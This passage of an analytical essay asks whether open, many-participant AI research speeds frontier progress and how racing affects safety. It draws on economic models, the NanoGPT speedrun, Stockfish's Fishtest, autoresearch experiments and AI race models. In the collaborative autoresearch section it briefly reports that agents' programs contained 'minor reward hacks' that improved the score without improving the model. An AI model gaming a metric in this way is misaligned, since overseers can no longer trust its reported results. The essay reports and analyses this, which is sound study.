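Free software can affect the frontier indirectly. A library that correctly reads badly labelled web pages would recover a little more training text. Popular products might also lead investors to spend more on AI research. If products lag far behind what existing models can do, better tools could produce a burst of new products and investment without any new research.

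### How research effort becomes progress

Economists describe research with an idea production function, a formula for how quickly new ideas appear. The version most often applied to AI comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. In the notation of Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it is:

progress per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for their productivity. A is the stock of knowledge, which for AI might mean how efficiently algorithms use compute. The exponent λ is at most 1. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate. A positive β means ideas get harder to find, so each further 1 per cent gain in knowledge takes more research than the last.

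The first three premises fit this formula easily. More participants raise L, less duplication raises λ, and sharing gives each participant access to more of A.

Suppose participation quadruples and λ is 0.5. Progress is then 4^0.5 = 2 times as fast at first. If the number of researchers would otherwise have stayed constant, every later level of knowledge takes half as long to reach.

In fact, the number of researchers has been growing quickly. Tadepalli's figures imply that staff at leading AI companies multiplied by about 2.4 each year. At that rate, the research workforce would soon have quadrupled anyway, so progress can get ahead by at most:

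ln(4) ÷ ln(2.4) ≈ 1.6 years

The values of λ and β do not affect this limit, but they do determine how much progress is made in 1.6 years. Tadepalli collects estimates of λ/β that range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. A lasting fourfold increase in researchers would therefore eventually make algorithms between 4^0.83 = 3.2 and 4^1.89 = 13.7 times as efficient as they would otherwise be. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cautions that such estimates come from years when compute was also growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to research may have come from compute.

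The example overstates an open platform's effect, because quadrupling its participants does not quadruple all AI research. If the platform starts with 1 per cent of the world's research effort, quadrupling that effort raises the total by 3 per cent. Frontier progress becomes about 1.5 per cent faster, and its eventual lead is only 12 days. Meanwhile, the platform's own research could go twice as fast, so the new participants could do a lot to narrow its gap with the frontier while hardly speeding up the frontier itself.

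### If people cannot replace compute

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that leading AI researchers judge that if all the most brilliant people in the world worked at one AI company, but with a hundredth of its current compute, they would probably make less progress than the company makes today.

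Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. If it is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. With equal weight on compute K and labour L, research effort is:

effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

This effort replaces L in the idea production function. The table shows what happens if the number of people rises while compute stays the same, again with λ = 0.5.

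| σ | Effort with 4 times the people | Speed of progress with 4 times the people | Effort with unlimited people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times | No limit |
| 1 | 2.0 times | 1.4 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 1.9 times | 1.4 times | 32 times |
| 0.61 | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 3 times |
| 0 | No change | No change | No change |

For a fourfold increase in people, the value of σ matters little unless it is close to zero. It matters much more when labour becomes almost unlimited, as it might with AI researchers. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that if σ = 0.83, even an endless supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times faster.

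The speed-up also depends on the relative weights of labour and compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) cites an estimate for OpenAI that gives compute about two-thirds of the weight, with σ = 1. Quadrupling the number of people would then speed up progress by 26 per cent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives labour a weight of 0.7, based on labour's share of research spending in general, which would make the gain 62 per cent. The lower figure is probably the better guide, since AI research uses unusually large amounts of compute.

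### Attempts to measure substitution

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies used more of it per employee. The size of that increase, relative to the change in price, indicates how easily they could substitute compute for people. The estimate was 2.58, which means that the two replace each other easily.

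Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by how many near-frontier experiments researchers could run. This number may limit their progress, because bigger frontier models need bigger experiments. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more large experiments.

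The data are too weak to choose between these results. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, where it was 1 to 3, and they applied it to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that implies a ratio of 9 to 1, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of research.

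Past growth in compute gives some reason to doubt that σ is very low for total compute. Since the early 2010s, compute for AI experiments has grown far faster than the number of researchers. If people and compute could not replace each other at all, the extra compute should have stopped being useful. But experiments have also grown larger, so this is weaker evidence about σ for near-frontier experiments.

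Later work has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. Tadepalli uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but takes this value from an existing economic model. That value describes how well AI labour can replace human researchers, and leaves out the compute needed for experiments.

How much an open platform can speed up progress depends heavily on whether small experiments predict what will work in large networks. If results from experiments a thousandth of frontier size carry over, the same compute can run a thousand times as many useful experiments, and someone with a single graphics card can contribute. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that improvements in pre-training algorithms increased efficiency by 1.5 times a year at small scale but 2.5 times at frontier scale. Some of the best methods may therefore show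 their value only in networks too large for most participants to train.

### Coordination and copying

Coordination also gets harder as a group grows. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to consult each other, while 40 people form 780. At the Paris workshop, Anthony Annunziata of IBM and the AI Alliance said the coalition's main challenge was designing the collaboration, more than any lack of capacity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows why this could be difficult. Someone must design an improvement, write tests for it, build software to try it at scale, catch bugs and add it to the main training run. A failure at any stage can hold up the whole process.

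Participants can avoid much of this overhead if they do not need to talk to one another. Gesmundo's agents coordinated only through shared storage, and most contributors to free software deal with maintainers instead of with every other contributor. But the maintainers have more work to review each time somebody joins. The exponent λ is meant to include such overhead, but estimates based on companies may not apply to strangers on an open platform.

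Companies can also use an open project's findings while keeping their own secret. Suppose an open project discovers a method that halves the compute needed to train a network of a given quality. A company with 1,000 times the project's compute can use the method too, so its advantage remains 1,000-fold. If the company also makes a private discovery that makes its training 1.5 times as efficient, its advantage grows to 1,500-fold. A licence can require companies to share changes to code or weights that they redistribute, but it cannot stop them from using an idea they read about.

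Companies can copy open projects' findings, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants those projects to catch up. But copying helps advance the frontier, because companies can apply a finding at a scale the open project could never reach. Companies sometimes publish useful work too, for example to weaken a rival that sells something similar.

### AI agents as research labour

The argument for broad participation assumes that research labour is scarce and that people have to supply it. AI agents are making both assumptions less reliable. Before June 2026, agent effort at OpenAI's research organisation was below human effort. By mid-August, the organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, and Pistillo and colleagues report that the ratio had reached 5.7 by November. They also report that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any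 one time in August. By comparison, the Pluralis-8B run attracted only hundreds of applicants.

Suppose 1,000 human researchers are working on a problem and 1,000 volunteers of equal ability join them. With λ = 0.5 and enough compute, progress becomes 41 per cent faster. If the original researchers also have agents doing 5.7 times as much work as they do, total effort before the volunteers join is 6,700 workdays per day. The volunteers then raise total effort by only 15 per cent and speed up progress by 7 per cent. This treats an agent's workday as equal to a person's, which probably overstates what agents achieve, but the volunteers' speedup would still be less than 41 per cent if an agent's workday were worth much less.

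Participants could use agents too, but at a higher price. By August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Giving 1,000 participants $600 a day for a year would cost $219 million. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that model developers pay only what the computation costs them and can use new models before anyone else.

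When agents do the research, the amount of research labour therefore depends on compute. In one model Ord describes, AI labour equals the compute available for research multiplied by how efficiently the AI uses it. A company with 1,000 times a platform's compute would have 1,000 times as much AI labour, even if both used the same AI. Cunningham and colleagues add that better AI models bring a company more revenue, which pays for more chips. A platform that gives its network away has no comparable source of revenue.

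AI agents still rely on human judgement. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of the agents' output, and people still chose the research priorities. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that its model Claude is waiting for a person during about 80 per cent of session time. More human judgement could therefore be valuable, though outsiders can't easily provide it for experiments on a company's unreleased models.

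*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* predicts that people will contribute better problems, deeper results, connections that would otherwise be missed, and judgement about what matters. That would favour a platform with participants from many professions. A bridge engineer may know which inspection errors are dangerous, even if an agent can write better training code. But the need for human direction is shrinking. Pistillo and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

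Extra participants would matter even less to the frontier if AI research began to accelerate without additional people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require each one-point improvement on Epoch AI's capability index to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual effect was 9 per cent and rising. Tadepalli later ran simulations and found that the conditions for such an acceleration held in 49 per cent of them, but warns against reading this figure as a probability. Ord expects such an acceleration to widen the gap between the leading AI system and a rival a few months behind.

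AI agents weaken the premise about data less than the other premises. A company can run more agents to get more ideas and experiments, but the agents cannot learn from records that a hospital refuses to release.

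## What do open research communities show about the pace of progress?

Economic models cannot show how much broad participation speeds up research, because nobody has reliable values for their parameters. Some open communities provide more direct evidence, since they publish a record of every improvement. Most of these communities improve a shared program rather than a shared neural network, and few can be compared with a similar group working in private. Two studies from biology have better comparison groups, but they measure research papers and products, not AI capability.

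### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. They may change almost anything except the text. Luck affects each run, so they must submit enough runs to show at the 1 per cent significance level that their average loss meets the target.

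Training took 45 minutes with the starting program. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when training took 1.43 minutes and was 31 times as fast as at the start. In June, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reported that the company's own AI system had cut the time to 77.5 seconds, from a previous best of 79.7.

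Contestants made training 15 times as fast in less than eight months, but only about twice as fast again in the next 14. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from the later period, none of which saved more than about four seconds. By May 2026, three Yale students went through dozens of failed experiments to save 0.6 seconds, as they recount in *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026). These small gains still add up because everyone can start from the latest record.

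METR also sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Methods taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing methods by 3.0, and new inventions by 1.6. These factors multiply to roughly the total speedup. So the community was mostly collecting and combining what others had already published. Inventions accounted for one of the first 20 records and a third of the later ones.

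The most influential invention was Muon, an optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into weight changes). The update to a layer is a matrix G, which can be written as

G = U S Vᵀ

where U and V give directions and S gives the size of the update in each direction. A few directions usually dominate. Muon replaces G with approximately UVᵀ, which makes the sizes nearly equal, so the network also learns in directions that would otherwise hardly change. Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, and developers later used it to train two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

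Muon shows that an open contest on a small network can produce a method that works on large ones. Jordan also used the whole October 2024 program to train a network 12 times as big. Training it to match the original GPT-2 on one benchmark cost $233, compared with $576 for the older program. But Jordan expects some of the contest's other tricks to fail on larger networks.

Nobody knows how fast 36 people at one company would have progressed on the same problem, or how many attempts failed without being published. Contestants share methods but not weights, since each trains the network from scratch. The contest is therefore good evidence that strangers can build on one another's training methods, but it does not test whether they can all train one network together.

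The format also works for other kinds of model. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a contest for models that analyse tables of data, in which the training time fell from 74.32 minutes to 0.92.

### Volunteers who test a chess program

Stockfish, the chess program that Leela Chess Zero beat in 2019, has used a volunteer testing system called Fishtest since 2013. A developer submits a change to the code, and volunteers' computers play the new version against the old one. A statistical test stops the match once the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the change.

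For version 15, the Stockfish team tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, or one in 65. Volunteers' computers played roughly a billion games in a year, which suggests that testing a typical change took tens of thousands of games.

In *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*, a forum thread from the launch, one developer wrote that a single person had previously run the tests and that this had been "a real bottleneck". The programmer of a rival engine, Houdini, disagreed. He thought good ideas were the hard part, and said that a couple of cheap servers could play 100,000 games a day. Fishtest plays a billion games a year, which is 27 times that rate. Another participant saw a benefit in letting everyone know which ideas had been tried and which had failed. That record could prevent a lot of repeated work, since the team rejected more than 98 per cent of changes for version 15.

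Stockfish has kept improving, and version 18 is up to 46 points stronger than version 17 on the Elo scale of playing strength. A 46-point advantage means scoring about 57 per cent against the older version. How much of Stockfish's progress Fishtest caused is harder to determine, because computers and chess algorithms also improved. Other open projects helped too, including Leela Chess Zero, whose data the Stockfish team has used to train its program's neural network.

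The gains Fishtest measures for accepted changes are also too high on average, because a change is more likely to pass if it was lucky in its test games. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*, the program's total improvement is usually smaller than the sum of the gains measured for each change.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a short program that lets an AI agent do the experimenting. adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, describes how it works:

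1. A person writes instructions about what to explore.
2. The agent edits the program that trains a small language model. It may not touch the data or the scoring.
3. The computer trains the model for exactly five minutes.
4. The scoring program measures bits per byte, the number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions. Lower is better.
5. The agent keeps the edit if the score improved and otherwise restores the old version. It then tries another edit.

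Karpathy's agent can run 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight. In a run on a larger version of the task, it completed 276 experiments and kept 29 changes, according to Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports 700 experiments in two days, which may cover more than one run.

The improvements cut the time needed to train a model of GPT-2's quality by 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Latent Space reports that about 20 of the changes worked together and carried over to a larger model. In one case the agent noticed that the programmers had left part of the network without regularisation, which discourages large weights. But some gains from one session disappeared in the next, and Karpathy called the results "fragile".

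Karpathy then proposed a collaborative version modelled on SETI@home, in which volunteers' computers searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. He compared a single agent to one PhD student and wanted "to emulate a research community of them".

### What the collaborative versions found

Volunteers soon built autoresearch@home, in which agents on different people's machines share their best program and a record of failed experiments. BestHub's *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights* reports that the project grew from 13 agents to 81 in four days. One agent produced 5,895 hypotheses that nobody tested, so the project had more ideas than it had the computing power to test.

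The largest gain in BestHub's list, 0.007 bits per byte, came from halving the batch size and taking more training steps. Halving the batch size had already been the biggest improvement in one of Karpathy's own runs. The agents gained a further 0.004 from changes such as different starting weights.

One agent ran 100 experiments that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines details such as the starting weights. Scores varied by about 0.002. If that is the standard deviation, the best of 2,300 useless changes would appear to improve the score by about 0.007 through luck alone. The batch-size gain is probably real, since separate runs found it, but many of the smaller ones may not be. BestHub's list does not show how many of the gains the agents confirmed by repeating the experiment.

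Recursive later removed what it called minor reward hacks, which are ways of improving the score without making the model better, from the community's best program. It then ran the program with ten seeds and got an average of 0.9372 bits per byte. Recursive's own system, which started from the same program as the community, reached 0.9109. The community's program needed about 1.3 times as much training time as Recursive's to match the quality of Karpathy's first overnight result.

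So one company's system did better than dozens of people with hundreds of agents. This does not show that working alone is more efficient, because Recursive and the community may have used different amounts of computing power or AI models of different quality. The models behind Recursive's system may also have learned about methods that the community had used or created.

The Hyperspace network's claims were even stronger but were based on a smaller experiment. Its 35 agents ran 333 experiments in one night, training very small language models on astrophysics papers. When one agent found that a standard way of setting the starting weights reduced the loss by 21 per cent, the finding reached 23 other agents within hours. Agents on ordinary laptops focused on changes like this because they lacked the computing power for larger searches.

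Adlrocha writes that the network of agents independently rediscovered, in 17 hours, methods that took researchers at Google and OpenAI about eight years to develop. "Independently" is misleading, because language models are trained on text that describes these methods. One of the methods is RMSNorm, which keeps the numbers inside a neural network at a steady size. Hyperspace uses switching to RMSNorm as its example of a hypothesis an agent might test. The agents also started with a very basic neural network, which standard methods could easily improve. The experiment shows how quickly agents can spread a finding, but not that they can produce new ones.

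### Does sharing itself help?

A fair test would give sharing agents and isolated agents the same resources. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, came close to this. Their nine agents post proposals to a forum, criticise one another's ideas before anyone runs them, and form new teams when progress stalls. The researchers compared this system with isolated agents, and with agents that shared everything but had to stay in teams assigned at the start:

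| Task | Isolated agents | Sharing, with assigned teams | Sharing, with changing teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a drug side effect on the heart | 0.853 | 0.807 | 0.867 |
| Predicting communication between cells | 0.435 | 0.628 | 0.924 |
| Predicting how drugs bind to blood proteins | 0.784 | 0.811 | 0.873 |
| Training a language model (lower is better) | 0.9833 | 0.9833 | 0.9777 |

The full system performed best on every task. On the language-model task, the same one autoresearch uses, its improvement on the starting score of 0.998 was 38 per cent larger than that of the isolated agents. Sharing with assigned teams helped on two tasks, made no difference on one and worsened results on another. The benefit thus depends on how a group organises itself as well as on what it shares, which makes it hard to predict how well strangers on an open platform would do.

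In a separate comparison, Gao and colleagues' agents needed 34 experiments to reach a score that a single autoresearch agent reached after 65. But they used more AI reasoning, because they also had to discuss their plans.

In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research*, Shen, Yi and colleagues (2026) found that a single agent soon ran out of useful changes, while several agents working in parallel quickly accumulated small improvements. The parallel system had an advantage in this comparison because it could test up to four programs per round, while the single agent tested one. Agents that took turns editing the same program could attempt deeper changes, but their code crashed more often.

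Prime Intellect's experiments show how much AI agents can gain from a community's published work. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents made about 10,000 runs on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. They reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990, but relied heavily on methods that people had just submitted. When the researchers required them to use only original ideas, the agents made no progress.

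The researchers later tested newer models without internet access. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that the best run took 2,726 steps, while the community had cut the number from a baseline of 3,290 to 2,600. One isolated agent achieved 82 per cent of the community's improvement in under nine days. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The result suggests that AI agents are quickly reducing the advantage of a community, although their knowledge still came largely from published research.

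Participants in these experiments shared programs and findings, but *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents that also shared weights. For the first 15.8 hours, the agents read one another's files but didn't write notes for one another or use one another's trained models. The operator then told them that only the team's result would count. After one agent first used a new training method, all four were using it within six hours.

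From hour 21, every new best model was either a merger of several agents' models or a further-trained version of such a merger. Of the 32 models evaluated after hour 84, 28 built on training by all four agents. This experiment is the closest of these cases to a shared network, though all the agents worked for one operator on one set of tasks. It also suggests that participants may not share useful work unless they benefit when the group succeeds.

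### Two natural experiments in biology

The effect of openness is difficult to measure because the most promising discoveries may be more likely both to be made open and to attract many researchers. Economists can avoid this problem by studying cases where access changed for reasons unrelated to how promising a discovery was.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) studied genetically engineered mice. The chemical company DuPont controlled rights to the Oncomouse, which is prone to cancer, and to Cre-lox, a technique for changing genes in chosen tissues. Its licences restricted how scientists could share such mice. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health made agreements with DuPont that greatly eased these restrictions for academics.

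The economists counted citations to the papers that had first described particular mice. They compared mice covered by the agreements with mice made by other methods:

effect = (change for affected mice) − (change for other mice)

If citations to an affected mouse rise from 10 to 14 a year while citations to other mice rise from 10 to 12, the estimated effect is 2 extra citations a year. The rise for the other mice indicates how much citations to the affected mouse would probably have risen anyway. This method removes permanent differences between the groups, but it assumes that their citations would otherwise have followed the same trend.

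Research on the affected mice increased significantly. Much of the increase came from scientists and institutions that had not worked with those mice before, and research directions became more varied. This supports the argument that open access attracts new people with different ideas.

In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2013) studied human genes, some of which the company Celera sequenced before the public Human Genome Project did. Celera's contracts restricted how others could use and redistribute its data. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, and the project had sequenced all of Celera's genes by 2003.

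Williams compared Celera's genes with genes that were already public. Celera's genes might have been less interesting to begin with, so she also compared research on the same gene before and after it became public. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and the development of diagnostic tests by about 20 to 30 per cent, and the effects continued after the restrictions ended.

Sampat and Williams (2019), however, found in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* that gene patents had little or no effect on later research on average. Patents require inventors to publish their inventions, whereas Celera's contracts limited access to the data.

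These studies provide better evidence of cause and effect than the AI cases, but a shared network may not have an effect of the same size. A scientist who starts working on a newly opened gene may have stopped working on another, so research on one gene can grow by 25 per cent without total research growing as much. AI researchers also share much of their work already, so an open platform would change their access less than the end of Celera's restrictions changed access to its genes.

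### Can every task have a quick score?

The AI and chess projects all had fast, objective ways to judge contributions:

| Case | What measures success | Time needed | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Training time to a fixed loss | Minutes, with repeated runs | None |
| Fishtest | Results of chess games | Tens of thousands of games | None |
| autoresearch@home | Bits per byte | Five minutes | None |
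| AutoScientists, language-model task | Bits per byte | Five minutes | Isolated agents |
| Engineered mice | Citations | Years | Unaffected mice |
| Human genes | Research and diagnostic tests | Years | Public genes |

A quick score lets a community try thousands of ideas and discard nearly all of them. *Athanor* likewise notes that sharing helps when agents can tell which teammates' results are worth building on. The biology studies show that openness can increase research without such a score, but scientists then have to judge the work themselves, which can take years.

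Many tasks on a platform open to anyone would be more like the biology cases. A program can check whether a translation matches a reference version, but a good translation may use different words. An engineer can compare a network's reading of a bridge inspection with an expert's, but if the expert missed a crack, the mistake may go unnoticed until someone repairs the bridge.

Participants could build a quick test from past cases with known answers, as the researchers did for the drug-binding task. Building one takes expert work for each new subject. Agents that run thousands of experiments against the same cases will also find changes that fit those cases only by chance, so a platform would need to keep some cases secret and replace them regularly. For a rare type of bridge damage, there may be too few cases to do this.

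## Would faster and more open progress leave less room for safety?

Researchers need time to learn how to keep powerful AI systems under control, and a developer may need a comfortable lead over its rivals before it can use that time. An open platform could leave them less time by speeding up progress, and could shrink the lead by helping rivals catch up. But it could also bring in outsiders who notice dangers that a company's own staff miss.

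### Bostrom's analysis of openness

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) covers most of the considerations. Bostrom uses "openness" mainly to mean publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas promptly and freely. In the short term, this lets more people use existing techniques at little cost, and Bostrom expects the benefits to outweigh the harms. Openness probably also speeds up research, because developers duplicate less work. However, a rule forcing every company to publish could slow research by making discoveries less profitable.

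The long-term assessment is less favourable, because losing control of a very capable AI could be catastrophic. Faster progress would leave less time for safety research, which might not speed up as much. Safety researchers already share much of their work, so they have less to gain from further openness. Bostrom thinks this effect is fairly weak, because a little more openness would change the pace of progress only modestly.

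Bostrom is more concerned that openness would bring rivals closer together. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in compute and data. Suppose the leader needs six months to build and test controls after the rest of its AI is finished. It can do this and still be first if it has a one-year lead, but with a two-month lead it must skip the work or let a rival overtake it. It faces the same choice if a safety measure makes its AI run much more slowly. Having more developers near the front also makes it more likely that one of them will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

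Open projects are too far behind to put this pressure on the leading company directly. But if one published a method the leader had kept secret, the companies in second and third place could use it to catch up.

Bostrom's assessment depends on what a project opens:

| What is open | Likely effect on long-term safety |
|---|---|
| Science and code | Brings rivals closer together, but does less harm early on, when the information would spread anyway |
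| Data | Similar to code, though many datasets are useful for only one application and some raise privacy problems |
| Safety methods | Good, if publishing them reveals little else |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed: society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals and governance | Generally good, because rivals who expect to share the benefits have less reason to rush |

A project could start open and close later, when the risks are greater. But if it can close at any time, its openness today doesn't guarantee that it will share the most valuable results.

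### A race that punishes caution

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the worry about close competition into a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

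score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs.

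Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, whose abilities happen to be 0.8 and 0.5. The result depends on what they know:

- **Neither team knows any ability, even its own.** If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs ε/2. Gain and loss balance when s × e/µ = 1/2, so both teams choose s = 0.5. The stronger team wins, with a 50 per cent risk of disaster.
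- **Each team knows only its own ability.** The equilibrium is s = c/2, so the teams choose 0.4 and 0.25. The stronger team wins by 0.4 to 0.25, with a 60 per cent risk.
- **Both teams know both abilities.** The leader sets s = lead/e = 0.3, which gives it a score of 0.5. The other team could match that only by abandoning all precautions. If the leader were any safer, its rival could overtake it and still have some chance of success. The risk is 70 per cent.

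The formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give these average risks over all possible abilities:

| Teams | Enmity e | µ | No information | Own ability known | All abilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Having more teams usually increases the risk. Less enmity between teams reduces it, and so does a higher µ, because ability then matters more and a team gains less by cutting corners. But when µ is high and teams know only their own ability, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

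The model also illustrates Bostrom's concern about close rivals. If openness halved the leader's advantage in the example from 0.3 to 0.15, the risk with full information would rise from 70 to 85 per cent. These percentages follow from assuming that the highest score always wins, that teams choose their safety level only once, and that precautions always slow a team down, so they are not forecasts.

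Competition can realistically discourage caution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious competitor. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which, once there are enough firms, all of them keep racing even though each expects success to leave it worse off. They do so because staying out would not protect a firm from a catastrophe caused by another.

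### When luck matters and rivals can respond

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. If k is a team's score, the first of two teams wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × (k₁ − k₂)))

A higher m makes a small lead more decisive. A lead of 0.1 wins 62 per cent of the time if m is 5, and 99 per cent of the time if m is 50. When m is low, luck matters more, which usually makes the race safer because a team gains less by cutting corners.

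It also makes knowing rivals' abilities safer than knowing only one's own, unless m is high (above about 6 in the researchers' main example). Teams that know they are evenly matched have a strong reason to cut corners only if a small lead will probably decide the race. Under secrecy, a team may take risks because it wrongly believes it is behind. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.

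Some research suggests that helping laggards catch up can reduce danger. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, studied when countries deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of that work as finding that a larger gap between rivals increases the risk if they are very hostile and reduces it if they are not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which a safe choice moved them forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Fear of falling behind helped explain the unsafe choices, even among players who did not otherwise seek risks. Openness could therefore make a laggard less reckless while leaving the leader less time for precautions.

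Restraint is easier when rivals can respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that can change speed at any time and would both lose all future profits in a disaster. The firms race if the risk of disaster is low, and may either race or both hold back if it is intermediate. If it is high, mutual restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities, because one can build a lead before the other reacts. Openness about capabilities therefore helps in this model, but it often does harm in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, partly because teams in that model choose only once and cannot reward a rival's caution.

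### What if everyone published everything?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, comes to a more surprising conclusion: complete openness could end the race. The model has three labs, and delay gives safety research time to make later AI less dangerous. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure of total danger, by at least 8.3 percentage points. That threshold has three parts:

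- 0.25 points because the lab prefers to earn its rewards sooner
- 0.5 points because it counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds
- 7.5 points because arriving earlier improves its chance of winning the market

If all labs publish every finding immediately and work from one shared frontier, no lab can get ahead, so the third part disappears. The second part disappears too, because a lab can't speed up its own system without speeding up everyone else's, so it weighs the whole danger against the time saved. The threshold falls to 0.25 points, the same as if the labs had agreed on a common pace.

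In Gan's example, the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses top experts lasts 18 months if the labs race and 69 months at the common pace. The probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent if they race and 6 per cent at the common pace. The 75 per cent is an assumption taken from a scenario, so the example illustrates the mechanism but does not estimate the actual danger.

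Gan and Bostrom disagree mainly because they consider different degrees of openness. Bostrom considers rivals that share methods but can still win, while Gan considers labs that cannot get ahead of each other. Gan acknowledges that delayed releases, private research and foreign rivals would weaken the result. Partial sharing may be worse than none. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that when being first is an advantage, companies with similar technologies are more likely to release AI too early.

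In Gan's model, openness makes AI safer by slowing progress, since nobody gains from being first. A platform's supporters therefore could not use the model to promise both faster progress and more safety. A volunteer platform also would not create the conditions in the model while the companies kept their own findings private.

### Does one shared project escape the race?

Participants who train one network together all get the same improvements, so they are not rivals within it. In the race model, a team without rivals has no reason to give up any safety, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. If every serious developer joined one platform, they would no longer be racing each other.

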